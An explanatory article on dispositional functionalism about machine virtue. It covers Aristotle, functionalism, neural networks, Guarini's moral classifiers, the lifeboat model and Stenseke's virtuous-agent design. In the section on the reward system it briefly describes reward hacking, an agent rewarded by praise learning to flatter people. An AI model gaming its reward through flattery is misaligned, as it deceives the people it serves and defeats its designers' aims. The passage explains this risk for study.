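# Dispositional Functionalism about Machine Virtue

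## Virtues, dispositions, functional roles and neural networks

Dispositional functionalism about machine virtue is the view that a virtue is a disposition, that a disposition is what it is because of the role it plays, and that an artificial neural network can play that role without anyone giving it moral rules. The philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean named the view, and Jakob Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents* (2021) turned it into a design for working machines. The view raises the question of whether a trained network can have courage or honesty, or can only act as if it did.

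### Dispositions

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, because it would shatter if someone did. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the blow is the stimulus condition and the shattering is the manifestation. People have dispositions too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* points out that a woman can be generous even when she is giving nothing away.

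The simplest definition turns the disposition into an "if" sentence. A thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. This is nearly right, and the cases where it goes wrong are instructive. Pack the glass in thick padding and a blow will no longer break it, though most people would go on calling it fragile. Now take a styrofoam dish, which makes a distinctive sound when struck, and put it near a man who hates that sound so much that he tears apart any dish that makes it. Strike the dish and it ends up in pieces, yet it was never fragile. So a thing can have the disposition and fail to give the response, and it can give the response without having the disposition. (The worry that a network only acts *as if* it were honest is a worry that the network is like the dish.)

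The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1997 that the definition should mention what is inside the thing. He had in mind a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live the instant a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, even though it is dead. On Lewis's definition, a thing is disposed to do M in C when it has some intrinsic property B, a property that does not depend on its surroundings, such that if C came about and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. For the glass, B is its molecular structure. To deal with the styrofoam dish, Lewis had to add that the breaking must come about through a direct and standard process, which excludes breaking by an angry bystander.

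Anjum, Lie and Mumford hold in *Dispositions and Ethics* that a disposition tends towards its outcome but does not guarantee it. A struck match may fail to light on a humid day, but it still tends to light, and it has no such tendency towards other possible outcomes, such as turning into a chicken. Character traits are also tendencies, so one lie does not prove that a person lacks honesty.

### Virtue

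A virtue is a lasting good trait of character, such as courage or honesty, that shows in what an agent notices, feels and does. Most later writers start from the account Aristotle gave about 2,400 years ago in *The Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that a virtue must be one of three things found in the soul: a passion, such as anger or fear; a faculty, which is the bare capacity to feel passions; or a state of character, which is a settled condition that makes a person stand well or badly towards the passions. People earn praise and blame for their virtues and vices, but not simply for feeling afraid or being able to feel afraid, so he concluded that virtues are states of character.

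People acquire these states by habit, whereas a stone thrown upwards ten thousand times will not acquire a tendency to rise. People become builders by building, lyre-players by playing the lyre, and brave by standing their ground in danger. Bad practice likewise produces bad builders and cowards.

Each virtue lies between an excess and a deficiency. The coward runs from everything, the rash man fears nothing, and courage lies somewhere between the two. The right point between the extremes depends on the person, so it is not simply their average. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, a trainer does not therefore prescribe six, which would be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Aristotle defines virtue as "a state of character concerned with choice, lying in a mean", where the mean is relative to the person and is what somebody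 with practical wisdom would choose. Practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it well. Some acts, such as murder, have no right amount.

The passage that matters most for machines comes in the fourth chapter of Book II, where Aristotle separates doing a just act from doing it as a just person does. Someone can produce a grammatical sentence by luck, or because somebody else suggested it, and not be a grammarian. In the crafts a good product is good whoever made it and however. An act can look exactly like a just act and still not count as justly done, because the agent must also meet three conditions:

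1. The agent has knowledge: it knows what it is doing.
2. The agent chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
3. The act proceeds from a firm and unchangeable character.

Aristotle holds that knowledge counts for little in whether someone possesses a virtue, while choice and a firm character count for everything. He adds that both result from often doing just and temperate acts.

Modern virtue ethics, which puts character before duties and consequences, adds detail to this picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a deeply entrenched disposition "to notice, expect, value, feel, desire, choose, act, and react" in characteristic ways. An honest woman tells the truth, but she also works with honest people where she can, is not amused by certain stories of trickery, and is distressed when those close to her cheat. A trader who deals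 fairly only because he fears being caught lacks most of this disposition, even if his accounts are spotless. Honesty has far more triggers and ways of showing itself than fragility does, so it is reckless to credit someone with honesty because of one act, or even a run of similar acts, without knowing the reasons behind them.

### Functional roles

Functionalism is the best-known theory on which a virtue, if it is a state of this kind, does not have to be a state of a living brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* explains the idea with mousetraps. One trap has a wooden base and a steel spring, another uses glue, and another is a box. They share no material and hardly any design, but each is a mousetrap because it can catch or kill mice. A diamond, by contrast, has to be carbon with a particular crystal structure, and a substitute just as hard and clear would not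 be a diamond. Functionalists think that mental states, like mousetraps, are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines a state's functional role as its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. On a deliberately crude account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to make a creature anxious, believe that its body has been harmed, and want the state to end. Pain also leads to wincing or moaning unless some stronger desire prevents it. Whatever physical state plays this role in a creature *realises* pain in that creature. In humans, it would be some kind of neural activity. If a state of a silicon device played the same role, then on this theory the device would be in pain, and pain would be multiply realised, meaning that different kinds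 of physical state could realise it.

Functionalism defines a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states. Leaving those relations out gives a different theory, behaviourism, which tried to define each mental state by behaviour alone. On that theory, believing that it will rain is, for instance, being disposed to take an umbrella. But a man who enjoys singing in the rain may have the belief and leave the umbrella at home. The belief leads him to take the umbrella only if he also wishes to stay dry, so its role has to include its links with wishes.

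The same choice yields two versions of the view about virtue. On the input–output version, a virtue depends only on which situations lead to which actions. On the inner-role version, it also depends on its links to the agent's beliefs, aims and emotions. As long as every lie carries some risk of exposure, the fearful trader and an honest one may act identically. They still differ in character on the inner-role version, but on the input–output version they differ only if they would act differently in some situation, such as one where nobody could ever discover a lie.

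### Neural networks

The proposed realiser of machine virtue is an artificial neural network, and the smallest part of one is simple enough to work out by hand. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) traces it to 1943, when the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a model of how neurons cooperate. Their unit receives signals *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies each signal by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a threshold θ:

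*h* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

output = 1 if *h* > θ, and 0 otherwise

Such a unit could be part of a lifeguard robot. One input is 1 when somebody is in trouble in the water, the other is 1 when the robot can swim, and both weights are 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit fires only when both conditions are true. Lowering only the threshold, to 0.5, leaves the wiring the same but makes the unit fire when either condition is true, so the robot would go into the sea even when it cannot swim.

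Some tasks are impossible for a single unit, whatever its weights and threshold. Suppose a unit should fire only when exactly one of two inputs is on. To stay silent when both are off, it needs a θ of at least 0. To fire for either input alone, it needs *w*₁ > θ and *w*₂ > θ. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publicised this limitation in a 1969 book, and funding for the field became scarce for a time.

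Adding a hidden layer of units between the input and the output solves this problem. One hidden unit fires when at least one input is on, and another fires only when both are. An output unit with a threshold of 0.5 then gets every case right if it gives the "at least one" unit a weight of 1 and the "both" unit a weight of −1. Deep networks stack many hidden layers and have far more weights than anyone could set by hand.

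Training sets them instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual procedure when examples with known answers are available. The weights start at random values. The trainer's program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would bring the two closer. Then it does so again, typically hundreds of thousands of times. If *D* is the average squared difference between actual and desired outputs, each step replaces a weight *w* with

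*w* − η · ∂*D*/∂*w*

where the derivative ∂*D*/∂*w* measures how much *D* would change with a small change in that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. (A hard threshold has no useful slope, so networks trained in this way use units whose output rises smoothly.) Backpropagation is the method for computing these derivatives through the hidden layers. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that it could teach a network tasks that are impossible without a hidden layer. In reinforcement learning, a score for how well an action turned out takes the place of the desired answer.

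In 1986, Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs, first on a set with many irregular verbs and then on 460 verbs that were mostly regular. After about 200 rounds it had learned them all, and it did fairly well on verbs outside its training set. Partway through training it made mistakes like "broked", much as children do. Nobody had programmed in a rule to add "-ed", and it is disputed whether the network had in some sense acquired that rule anyway. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince found that it handled some new regular verbs badly.

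The network acquired a set of weights, which stay in place when it receives no input. These weights underlie its responses roughly as a glass's molecular structure underlies its breaking, so it is natural to describe a trained network in terms of dispositions.

### Rules, outcomes and traits

Philosophers often introduce the main approaches to ethics with the case of someone who obviously needs help. A deontologist will point to a moral rule that requires helping, a utilitarian will point to the good it does, and a virtue ethicist will say that helping would be kind. One can build a machine based on any of these approaches.

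The three machines would arrive at their responses to a drowning swimmer in different ways. The rule machine searches its list of conditional instructions and follows the one that fits, such as "if a person is in danger and rescue is possible, attempt a rescue". The outcome machine estimates the results of each available action, scores them and takes the action with the highest score. If the swimmer is nearly beyond saving and losing the robot would leave the beach unguarded all summer, staying ashore may score higher. The trait machine's past training has left it in a state that makes it enter the water when it sees someone drowning, without a stored instruction about rescue or a calculation of results. Stenseke likewise describes a courageous agent as taking the risk because that is what a courageous agent does, not to obey a rule or secure the best outcome. The agent must also be able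 to swim, since nobody can act bravely without the means to act.

An artificial virtuous agent is a machine designed so that learned traits, not programmed moral rules, determine how it acts. Each of its units follows the threshold rule, but that rule is about sums, not danger or swimmers. A network can also learn to follow a moral rule, so the beach example describes pure types that real systems may mix. Engineers took up rule-based and outcome-based designs first because rules resemble the conditional statements of ordinary code and outcomes resemble the quantities that optimisation programs already maximise. Stenseke cites a survey of more than fifty implementations of machine ethics, which found none with virtue ethics as its main focus.

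Developers of commercial AI systems now face the same choice between clear rules and cultivated judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants for Claude, its family of language models, which are large networks trained on text. It mostly favors judgment. Rules are more predictable, and violations are easier to identify, but rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. The document also suggests that training on a narrow rule may teach a broad trait. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when that does the user no good, may come to behave like something that cares more about protecting itself than about the user. The document still includes a few absolute prohibitions, and it warns that training may not produce the character it describes.

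## The argument that a neural network can have a virtue

Howard and Muntean, in *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), call their view "moral dispositional functionalism". They want moral machines to learn patterns from data on how people behave, instead of running on a rule-following procedure. The reasoning behind the view comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A virtue is a disposition.
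2. A disposition of this kind is what it is because of its functional role.
3. Different materials can realise the same functional role.
4. A neural network can learn the role of a virtue from cases, without anyone giving it moral rules.
5. So a neural network can have a virtue.

If premises 2 and 3 are true, being made of silicon does not prevent a system from having courage, just as using glue does not prevent a device from being a mousetrap. Premise 4 makes a positive claim about what networks can learn, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

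The argument needs a stronger claim than premise 1, because a virtue could be a disposition with something added, such as Aristotle's condition that the agent chooses the act for its own sake. The conclusion follows only if the role covers everything that makes the disposition a virtue. Someone who accepts Aristotle's condition can include it in the role, but premise 4 then requires a network to learn to choose acts for their own sake, which is much harder to show than that a network can learn to give the right responses.

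The role also has to account for the word "good" in "good trait of character". A robot that reliably swam into dangerous water to rob drowning people would have a stable disposition to face danger. An engineer could specify the role of that disposition exactly, but hardly anyone would call it a virtue. So the argument needs an account of which roles belong to virtues. Howard and Muntean draw on the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit for this account.

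### What moral words mean

In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) present moral functionalism as a thesis about what moral words mean. People share a rough theory of right and wrong, which Jackson and Pettit call folk morality, and a moral word gets its meaning from its place in that theory. The theory has three kinds of clauses. Input clauses lead from nonmoral descriptions to moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect one moral matter with another, as in "what is best is always permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs with conduct, such as the clause that people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

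Lewis worked out a method for turning a theory of this sort into definitions of its own terms. A toy theory with two moral words shows how it works:

*Hurting people for fun is wrong. Any act that is wrong is forbidden. People who believe that an act is forbidden tend not to do it.*

Now swap the moral words for variables, with *x*₁ in the place of "wrong" and *x*₂ in the place of "forbidden":

*Hurting people for fun has x₁. Any act that has x₁ has x₂. People who believe that an act has x₂ tend not to do it.*

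Call this *T*(*x*₁, *x*₂). The definition of "wrong" is then:

*y* is wrong if and only if (∃*x*₁)(∃*x*₂)[*y* has *x*₁ and *T*(*x*₁, *x*₂)]

In words, an act is wrong if it has the property that fills the "wrong" place in the theory. The right-hand side of the definition contains no moral word. Far too many properties fit the toy theory, but folk morality has many more clauses, so fewer properties fit it. Nearly all philosophers accept that two acts alike in every nonmoral respect must be alike morally, and the definition explains why.

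Jackson and Pettit's main argument is that their thesis explains how people argue about ethics. Critics of utilitarianism object that it would sometimes permit punishing the innocent, that it demands too much, and that nobody could live up to it. These objections concern an input clause, an internal role clause and an output clause, respectively. If utilitarians could answer all such objections to everyone's satisfaction after careful reflection, it is hard to see what would be left to argue about.

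A common reply is that the meaning of "wrong" stays the same while people argue about whether killing is always wrong, so their verdicts cannot be part of its meaning. Jackson and Pettit respond by asking what else could fix the meaning. They concede that people may never converge on a single theory, in which case some moral disagreements will be merely verbal. This matters for a machine that learns from human verdicts, because the people who supply them may not all mean the same thing by "wrong".

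Jackson and Pettit's thesis is about what moral terms mean, and an account of what "wrong" means does not settle what kind of thing can be honest. To conclude from the thesis that a machine can be virtuous, one has to add a premise such as this: *an agent has a virtue if some state of the agent plays the role that everyday morality gives to that virtue*. The thesis could help specify that role, but it gives no reason to think that a network could have a state that plays it.

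Peter Danielson used "moral functionalism" for a different thesis, that corporations, institutions and artificial agents can all be moral agents so long as they interact in a suitably rational way, for example by keeping promises and by limiting the benefits of cooperation to others who cooperate. *Artificial Moral Cognition* calls this "rational moral functionalism" to distinguish the two. The chapter also concedes that moral functionalism is compatible with most approaches to ethics, including those based on rules, utility or rights. Functionalism therefore does not favour virtues over rules, and Howard and Muntean take their emphasis on virtues from other sources, including Julia Annas's comparison of virtues with practical skills.

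### Two readings of "role"

Premises 2 and 4 both mention a role, and the argument works only if they mean the same one.

On the input–output version, the role of honesty is a pattern that links situations to actions. Premise 3 is then very easy to accept, because even a giant table with an entry for every situation would realise the role just by returning the right action. Premise 4 is also plausible, because networks are best at learning to match inputs to outputs. Premise 2 is the weak point, because it implies that the table would be honest.

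The fearful trader does not fit the pattern, because the pattern includes situations in which nobody could catch him. A defender of this version also has to accept that a big enough table can have a character, since the table fits the pattern.

On the inner-role version, honesty is also a matter of what the agent believes, wants and is distressed by. This is closer to what functionalists say about mental states, and it makes premise 2 much more convincing. Premise 3 becomes more demanding, because a material has to realise a whole set of states together with the links between them. Premise 4 now needs evidence that a network can learn these inner links, and a record of correct outputs does not supply it. (Jackson and Pettit's internal role clauses do not supply it either. They connect moral properties such as being best and being permissible, and these are not states of an agent's mind.)

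So anyone who defends premise 2 on the inner-role version and premise 4 on the input–output version is equivocating between the two. Howard and Muntean mostly keep to inputs and outputs. Stenseke quotes their emphasis on the "functional and behavioral nature of the moral agent", and their machine takes in data on human behaviour, not on human minds. They grant that moral judgment, reasoning and justification are harder for such a model to capture, and suggest that a machine's justification for an act could be a rationalisation it constructs afterwards.

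### Learning from cases

Premise 4 grew out of connectionism, the theory that networks of simple units can explain how minds work. The philosopher Paul Churchland argues in *Rules* that a fixation on moral rules may misrepresent what goes on inside people who are good at moral thinking. He had long been interested in how networks sort things by similarity. If a network has three hidden units with activities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, those numbers are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Each input has its own point, and training arranges the points so that the network can separate inputs that need different outputs.

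James Gips, a computer scientist, saw the appeal of combining virtue ethics with neural networks in *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1995). David DeMoss went further in *Aristotle, Connectionism, and the Morally Excellent Brain* (1998), and Stenseke counts him and Churchland among those who think connectionism could fully explain how people develop morally.

Neural networks also came up in a dispute about moral principles. Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, thinks that moral questions have right answers but that nobody needs rules or principles to find them. Jackson and colleagues asked how, in that case, anyone could learn the difference between right and wrong. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how.

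The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested the suggestion, first in a 2006 paper and then with larger sets of cases. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early network with 22 training cases. In two of them Jack kills Jill, which counts as permissible when innocent lives are saved but not when Jack makes a lot of money.

Guarini (2013), in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons*, gives the design. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and 1 output unit, plus 24 "context" units that store a copy of the hidden units' last activity. A case reaches the network one phrase at a time:

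1. The code for "Jill" goes in, the hidden units respond, and the context units copy the response.
2. The code for "kills" goes in. The hidden units now respond to this phrase together with the stored copy, so the network retains some trace of who is acting.
3. The process continues through the victim and any motives and consequences. At the end the output should be 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if it is not.

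The network can represent only two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. In the later runs Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. If every context unit feeds every hidden unit, as is usual in this design, there are 8 × 24 + 24 × 24 + 24 = 792 weights, many more than the number of training cases. A network of that size might memorise the training cases, so the test on new cases matters most. Howard and Muntean report that the 2006 networks predicted verdicts on cases outside their training set. But those cases were new combinations of the same elements, and the network has no way to represent a lie or a broken promise.

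Guarini trained networks in two ways. In one, the target output stays at 0 until the network has received the whole case. In the other, "subcase training", the network has to classify the case at each stage. With "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", it must classify the killing before it receives the motive and then revise that classification. Subcase training was always faster, and it worked for some networks that the other method could not train.

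It also makes the phrase "without anyone giving it moral rules" a slight overstatement. The trainer repeatedly told the network that a killing with no further details is impermissible, which comes close to teaching it that killing is wrong, even though nobody stated that rule explicitly.

### Did the network learn principles anyway?

Guarini thinks it did, in a sense. He distinguishes two kinds of moral standard. A total standard has no exceptions, so if killing is wrong and Jack killed Jill, then Jack did wrong. Under a contributory standard, a feature of an act only counts for or against it. Killing counts against an act, self-defence counts in its favour, and the verdict depends on which outweighs the other.

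The threshold unit from the previous section is a useful model of a contributory standard. Suppose "killing" has a weight of −2, "self-defence" has a weight of +3, and the unit fires for "permissible" when the sum is above 0. Killing alone yields −2 and is impermissible, while killing in self-defence yields +1 and is permissible. Each consideration has the same weight in every case. Guarini works with a looser version, in which a consideration's weight can vary from case to case but always counts in the same direction.

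Dancy's position is more radical, since he thinks that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another. A network with a hidden layer can treat features this way. For example, a unit that should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on needs a hidden layer because each input counts in favour of firing when the other is off and against it when the other is on. So we can't settle the question from the architecture alone and have to look at what a particular network has learned. Guarini argues that contributory standards describe his network's behaviour well, and his earlier *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) also used such networks to cast doubt on Dancy's suggestion.

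Premise 4 still holds, because it only rules out giving the network moral rules, and a network that works out contributory standards from examples would satisfy it. But the idea that networks vindicate ethics without principles has to be given up. Howard and Muntean, who present their own model as an illustration of particularism, acknowledge that Guarini's conclusion somewhat conflicts with particularism.

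### The lifeboat model

Howard and Muntean took their example from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1974 compared rich countries to crowded lifeboats surrounded by swimmers. Their model is a function that takes in a description of a case and returns a verdict:

*M*(facts, action, consequences, intentions) = right, wrong or neutral

In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, Muntean and Howard (2016) describe the aim as learning from data on typical human behaviour and then responding to new situations consistently with that data. The learning is supervised, so each training case comes with its answer. A separate rule-based filter can remove impossible cases, such as a boat picking up more swimmers than are in the water.

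The entry for intentions records motives such as taking a bribe, wanting to save one particular person, or being after the passengers' belongings. In two cases, an officer might pull the same swimmer into the same boat with the same results, but the swimmer has paid him in only one of them. If the training data gives different answers for the two cases, the network's verdict has to depend on the motive, which is an advance on looking at outcomes alone.

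But all of these motives belong to the officer. Howard and Muntean state that the intentions of the human actor are "just data, with no special status", and that they do not correspond to any internal function of the machine. A network can therefore learn that bribery makes a rescue wrong without having anything that plays the role of greed, or of resisting it. On the inner-role version, this rules out virtue in the lifeboat model, because the model only represents motives.

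Howard and Muntean want to find good networks by evolution as well as by training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights of one network whose wiring stays the same. In neuroevolution, a program creates a population of networks and scores each on how well it does the task. It replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the high scorers, often mixing parts of two "parents". After many generations, the survivors may do well at the task with wiring that nobody designed. The best-known method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), dates from 2002 and starts with very simple networks that gain units and connections over time. Howard and Muntean would let evolution change the weights, the wiring and the way the networks learn. The result should be an agent with "a minimal and optimal set of virtues".

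Successful networks in a population may differ in almost every weight and connection and still agree in their verdicts, so one could identify the virtue with the pattern they share. This fits premise 3, since the differently wired networks would be different realisers of one role. It fits less well with the ordinary idea that a virtue belongs to somebody. If nine out of ten people are honest, the agreement among the nine does not make the tenth honest, nor is it what makes each of the nine honest.

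### When every network rejects the label

Agreement among the networks raises a harder problem when it contradicts the answers in the data. Stenseke reports that the networks in Howard and Muntean's experiment learned to detect irregularities in moral data. Suppose all the best networks give the "wrong" answer on one lifeboat case, and the designers respond by changing its label. The designers may have corrected an inconsistency that the networks exposed, or they may have changed the standard to match the networks' answers.

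The unanimity of the networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that ten cases have exactly the same coded description, and that people labelled nine of them right (1) and one wrong (−1). A network has to give the same output *o* for all ten. Training pushes *o* towards the value that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

9(*o* − 1)² + (*o* + 1)²

The minimum is at *o* = 0.8, which is clearly on the side of "right". Any network that trains well on these cases will therefore "err" on the tenth, whatever its wiring, so training more such networks would add no evidence beyond what the first provides.

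The tenth label may be a mistake, or it may be the most perceptive one in the set. Suppose an officer passes over the nearest swimmer in all ten cases because he wants to save one particular person. In nine cases that person is the only doctor for miles, and in the tenth it is his brother. If the code has a single flag for "wants to save a particular person", the people who labelled the cases could see a difference that was missing from the networks' input. Changing the label would then discard a sound judgment only because the code could not express it. A particularist would add that practical wisdom is for noticing such exceptions.

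Guarini found a subtler version of this. In a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, a person wakes up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use that person's kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained his network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone for the same reason as impermissible, and it learned to do both. But on one measure of distance, the network's internal point for a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Some people have changed their minds about abortion after noticing a similarity of this kind, and Guarini takes no position on whether they should.

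The result depends on the distance measure. Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out each group is. Suppose one group on a line is centred at 0 with a typical spread of 3, and another is centred at 10 with a spread of 1. A point at 5 is equally far from both centres, but it counts as closer to the first group because it is about 1.7 spreads from that group's centre and 5 spreads from the other's. Guarini grants that the best measure is not always obvious.

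Revising a verdict to fit the others is a normal part of moral thinking. Jackson and Pettit expect folk morality to lose its inconsistencies as people reflect on it, and they call the result mature folk morality. But they mean reflection on reasons, and a case can be a statistical outlier even if there is no reason to reclassify it. People who had not seen the networks' answers could judge the case afresh, or the researchers could change one feature of it at a time to find out which one made the difference. If two cases turn out to have opposite labels but no morally relevant difference, the networks' answers have helped the researchers find a mistake. Without such a check, relabelling proves very little, because it can raise a network's score from 39 out of 40 to 40 out of 40 without changing the network.

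### From verdicts to actions

Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, calls the project promising in theory but objects that it is a search in infinitely many dimensions that would require a lot of computation. Each new unit or connection adds weights to adjust, and the proposal sets no limit on the number of units or connections. Stenseke adds that evolution is so random that excellent moral agents might never appear, even with unlimited computing power.

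This objection seems too strong as it stands. NEAT also searches a space with no upper limit, and it does so by starting with small networks and adding complexity only when that improves performance. Stenseke accepts that such methods have worked in well-defined environments. Unlike the lifeboat case, those environments have a clear score.

That makes Stenseke's complaint about fitness the more serious one. A program that plays a game wins or loses, and evolution can select the winners. Howard and Muntean want an agent that solves enough moral problems, but they leave it unclear what counts as solving one. If it means agreeing with the human labels, the evolved agent can be no better than the people who wrote them. If designers may also revise the labels to suit the networks, the fitness score partly depends on the networks it is supposed to select. Stenseke also thinks the claim that evolution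 gives the machine more moral autonomy is confused. Random trial and error can make a network less dependent on its programmers, but it does not follow that the network governs itself in the sense moral philosophers care about.

Stenseke's remaining criticism is that these networks only classify. The published results are fragmentary, and it is unclear how the agents would work in any situation that calls for more than a classification. This is also an objection to the claim that the networks have virtues, because even the input–output version of the view says that a virtue links situations to *actions*. A film critic who can always tell which characters are brave may still be a coward. By the same reasoning, neither Guarini's network nor the lifeboat model has a virtue on either version of the view.

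An engineer could connect a classifier to a robot and have the robot do only what the classifier marks as right. The machine would have a disposition to act, with a crude counterpart of Jackson and Pettit's output clauses. But often several acts are permissible, and the classifier gives no way to choose among them. Someone who never does anything impermissible may still be timid or stingy. Training on "right", "wrong" and "neutral" does not single out courage or generosity, so the robot would at best have a general tendency to avoid wrongdoing, plus an instruction from its engineer to follow the verdicts. In Stenseke's own agents, the learned trait selects the action directly, without a verdict, and what happens next determines how the trait changes.

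## How a network is built to learn virtues

In Stenseke's agents, the standard for judging the result of an act comes from *eudaimonia*, Greek for flourishing or living well. In one tradition of virtue ethics, virtues are the traits that help a person flourish. For these agents, flourishing means getting more of whatever good their designers specified.

### The six components

The input network comes first. It takes in readings from the environment, classifies the situation, and passes the readings to the relevant virtue, if there is one. In Stenseke's scheme, it represents the part of practical wisdom used to understand a situation. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, call a similar ability moral attention and give the example of a ride on a full bus. Sitting down is usually of no moral interest, but when an elderly woman gets on and finds no free seat, somebody should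 stand up, and the hard part is noticing this. An input network can fail to detect her or send the case to the wrong virtue. It is also unclear where to send a case when two virtues apply, as when honesty favours telling a painful truth and compassion favours silence. Stenseke suggests letting the stronger virtue prevail, ranking the virtues in advance, or training the input network to choose. He does not think the problem is serious, but the first two options are crude, since an agent whose honesty always outweighs its compassion will be blunt even with the dying.

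The second component is a set of virtue networks, which represent the virtues. Each one receives situations from the input network and selects an action. The simplest is a single threshold unit that selects between two acts, such as saving and not saving, and training should settle it somewhere between cowardice and recklessness. As the previous sections showed, a single unit is too simple for some tasks, so harder environments need larger networks. Stenseke grants that some values may be simply good rather than a balance between two extremes, and that others may balance more than two.

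Third, the action output turns the choice into movement or speech. This part reflects the view of Plato and Aristotle that a virtue helps a thing perform its function well, as sharpness helps a knife cut. A self-driving car with faulty brakes can hit a pedestrian even if its control system is careful. If the car then learns from the crash, it may change a trait that didn't cause it.

The outcome network takes in new readings after the act and classifies what happened, for example as "praise" or "blame". It represents another part of practical wisdom, understanding results. If it misclassifies sarcastic thanks as praise, the agent learns the opposite of what it should.

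The fifth part is the eudaimonic reward system, which stands for flourishing. It takes the classified outcome and outputs a signal indicating whether the act brought the agent closer to its good. The main danger is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers did not want. For example, an agent that is rewarded when people praise it may learn to flatter them. Berberich and Diepold connect this with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. School grades, for instance, stop being a good measure of education once students care only about grades. Berberich and Diepold propose that a moral machine should always remain uncertain about its reward function.

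The last component is the "phronetic" learning system, named after *phronesis*. It uses the reward signal to adjust the virtue that produced the act, making the agent more or less likely to repeat it. It represents practical wisdom as something that comes with experience, which is why Aristotle thought the young could not have it. The system can easily correct the wrong component. Stenseke suggests that an exceptionally bad result may mean the input network chose the wrong virtue, in which case that network should be corrected. But such a result may also be due to bad luck.

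### The formal model

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to describe such an agent, the Markov decision process, which leaves out the wiring. Stenseke writes the agent as a list of five items, ⟨*S*, *A*, Φ, *P*, γ⟩:

- *S* is the set of states, the situations that can arise.
- *A* is the set of actions.
- Φₐ(*s*, *s*′) is the eudaimonic reward for getting from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*.
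- *P*ₐ(*s*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

A policy π gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. Training aims at the best policy, π\*:

π\* = argmax over π of E[ Σ γᵗ Φ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | π ], with the sum running from *t* = 0 to infinity

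Here *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the state and action at step *t*. The factor γᵗ reduces the weight of later rewards, E is the average over the possible random outcomes when the agent follows π, and "argmax" gives the policy with the highest average.

The discount factor, γ, can determine which trait the agent learns. Suppose the agent receives 1 unit of praise immediately if it lies, or 3 units two steps later, when the facts come out, if it tells the truth. With γ = 0.5, telling the truth is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so the best policy is to lie. With γ = 0.9, it is worth 0.9² × 3 = 2.43, so the best policy is to tell the truth.

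The virtue belongs to π. (Stenseke in one place gives transition probabilities as an example of dispositions, but *P* describes how the world responds to the agent. The strength of the current affects *P*, and readiness to dive in is part of π.)

The formula also treats the state and the reward as known, so it leaves out what the input and outcome networks do. Stenseke addresses this with a version of the model in which the agent receives only observations. For example, a swimmer's raised arm may mean that the swimmer is drowning or waving hello. The agent keeps a probability for each possibility, say 30% for drowning, and acts on these probabilities.

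### One lesson, worked by hand

Suppose that the lifeguard robot's courage unit has two inputs, each between 0 and 1. "Need" measures how badly somebody needs help, and "danger" measures how risky the water is. The weights are 1.0 and −0.5, and the threshold is 0.4:

enter the water if 1.0 × need − 0.5 × danger ≥ 0.4

A swimmer is in serious trouble (need 0.9) in a strong current (danger 0.8). The sum is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the robot goes in. It never reaches the swimmer, another lifeguard has to rescue them both, and the crowd blames the robot. The learning system now makes the same act less likely. One simple rule is to subtract a tenth of each input from its weight (a tenth is also the learning rate in Stenseke's simulations):

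- need: 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91
- danger: −0.5 − 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.58

If the same situation comes up again, the sum is 0.91 × 0.9 − 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.355. That is below the threshold, so the robot stays ashore. With the same need in calmer water (danger 0.3), the sum is 0.645 and the robot still goes in, so it has become more cautious but not cowardly.

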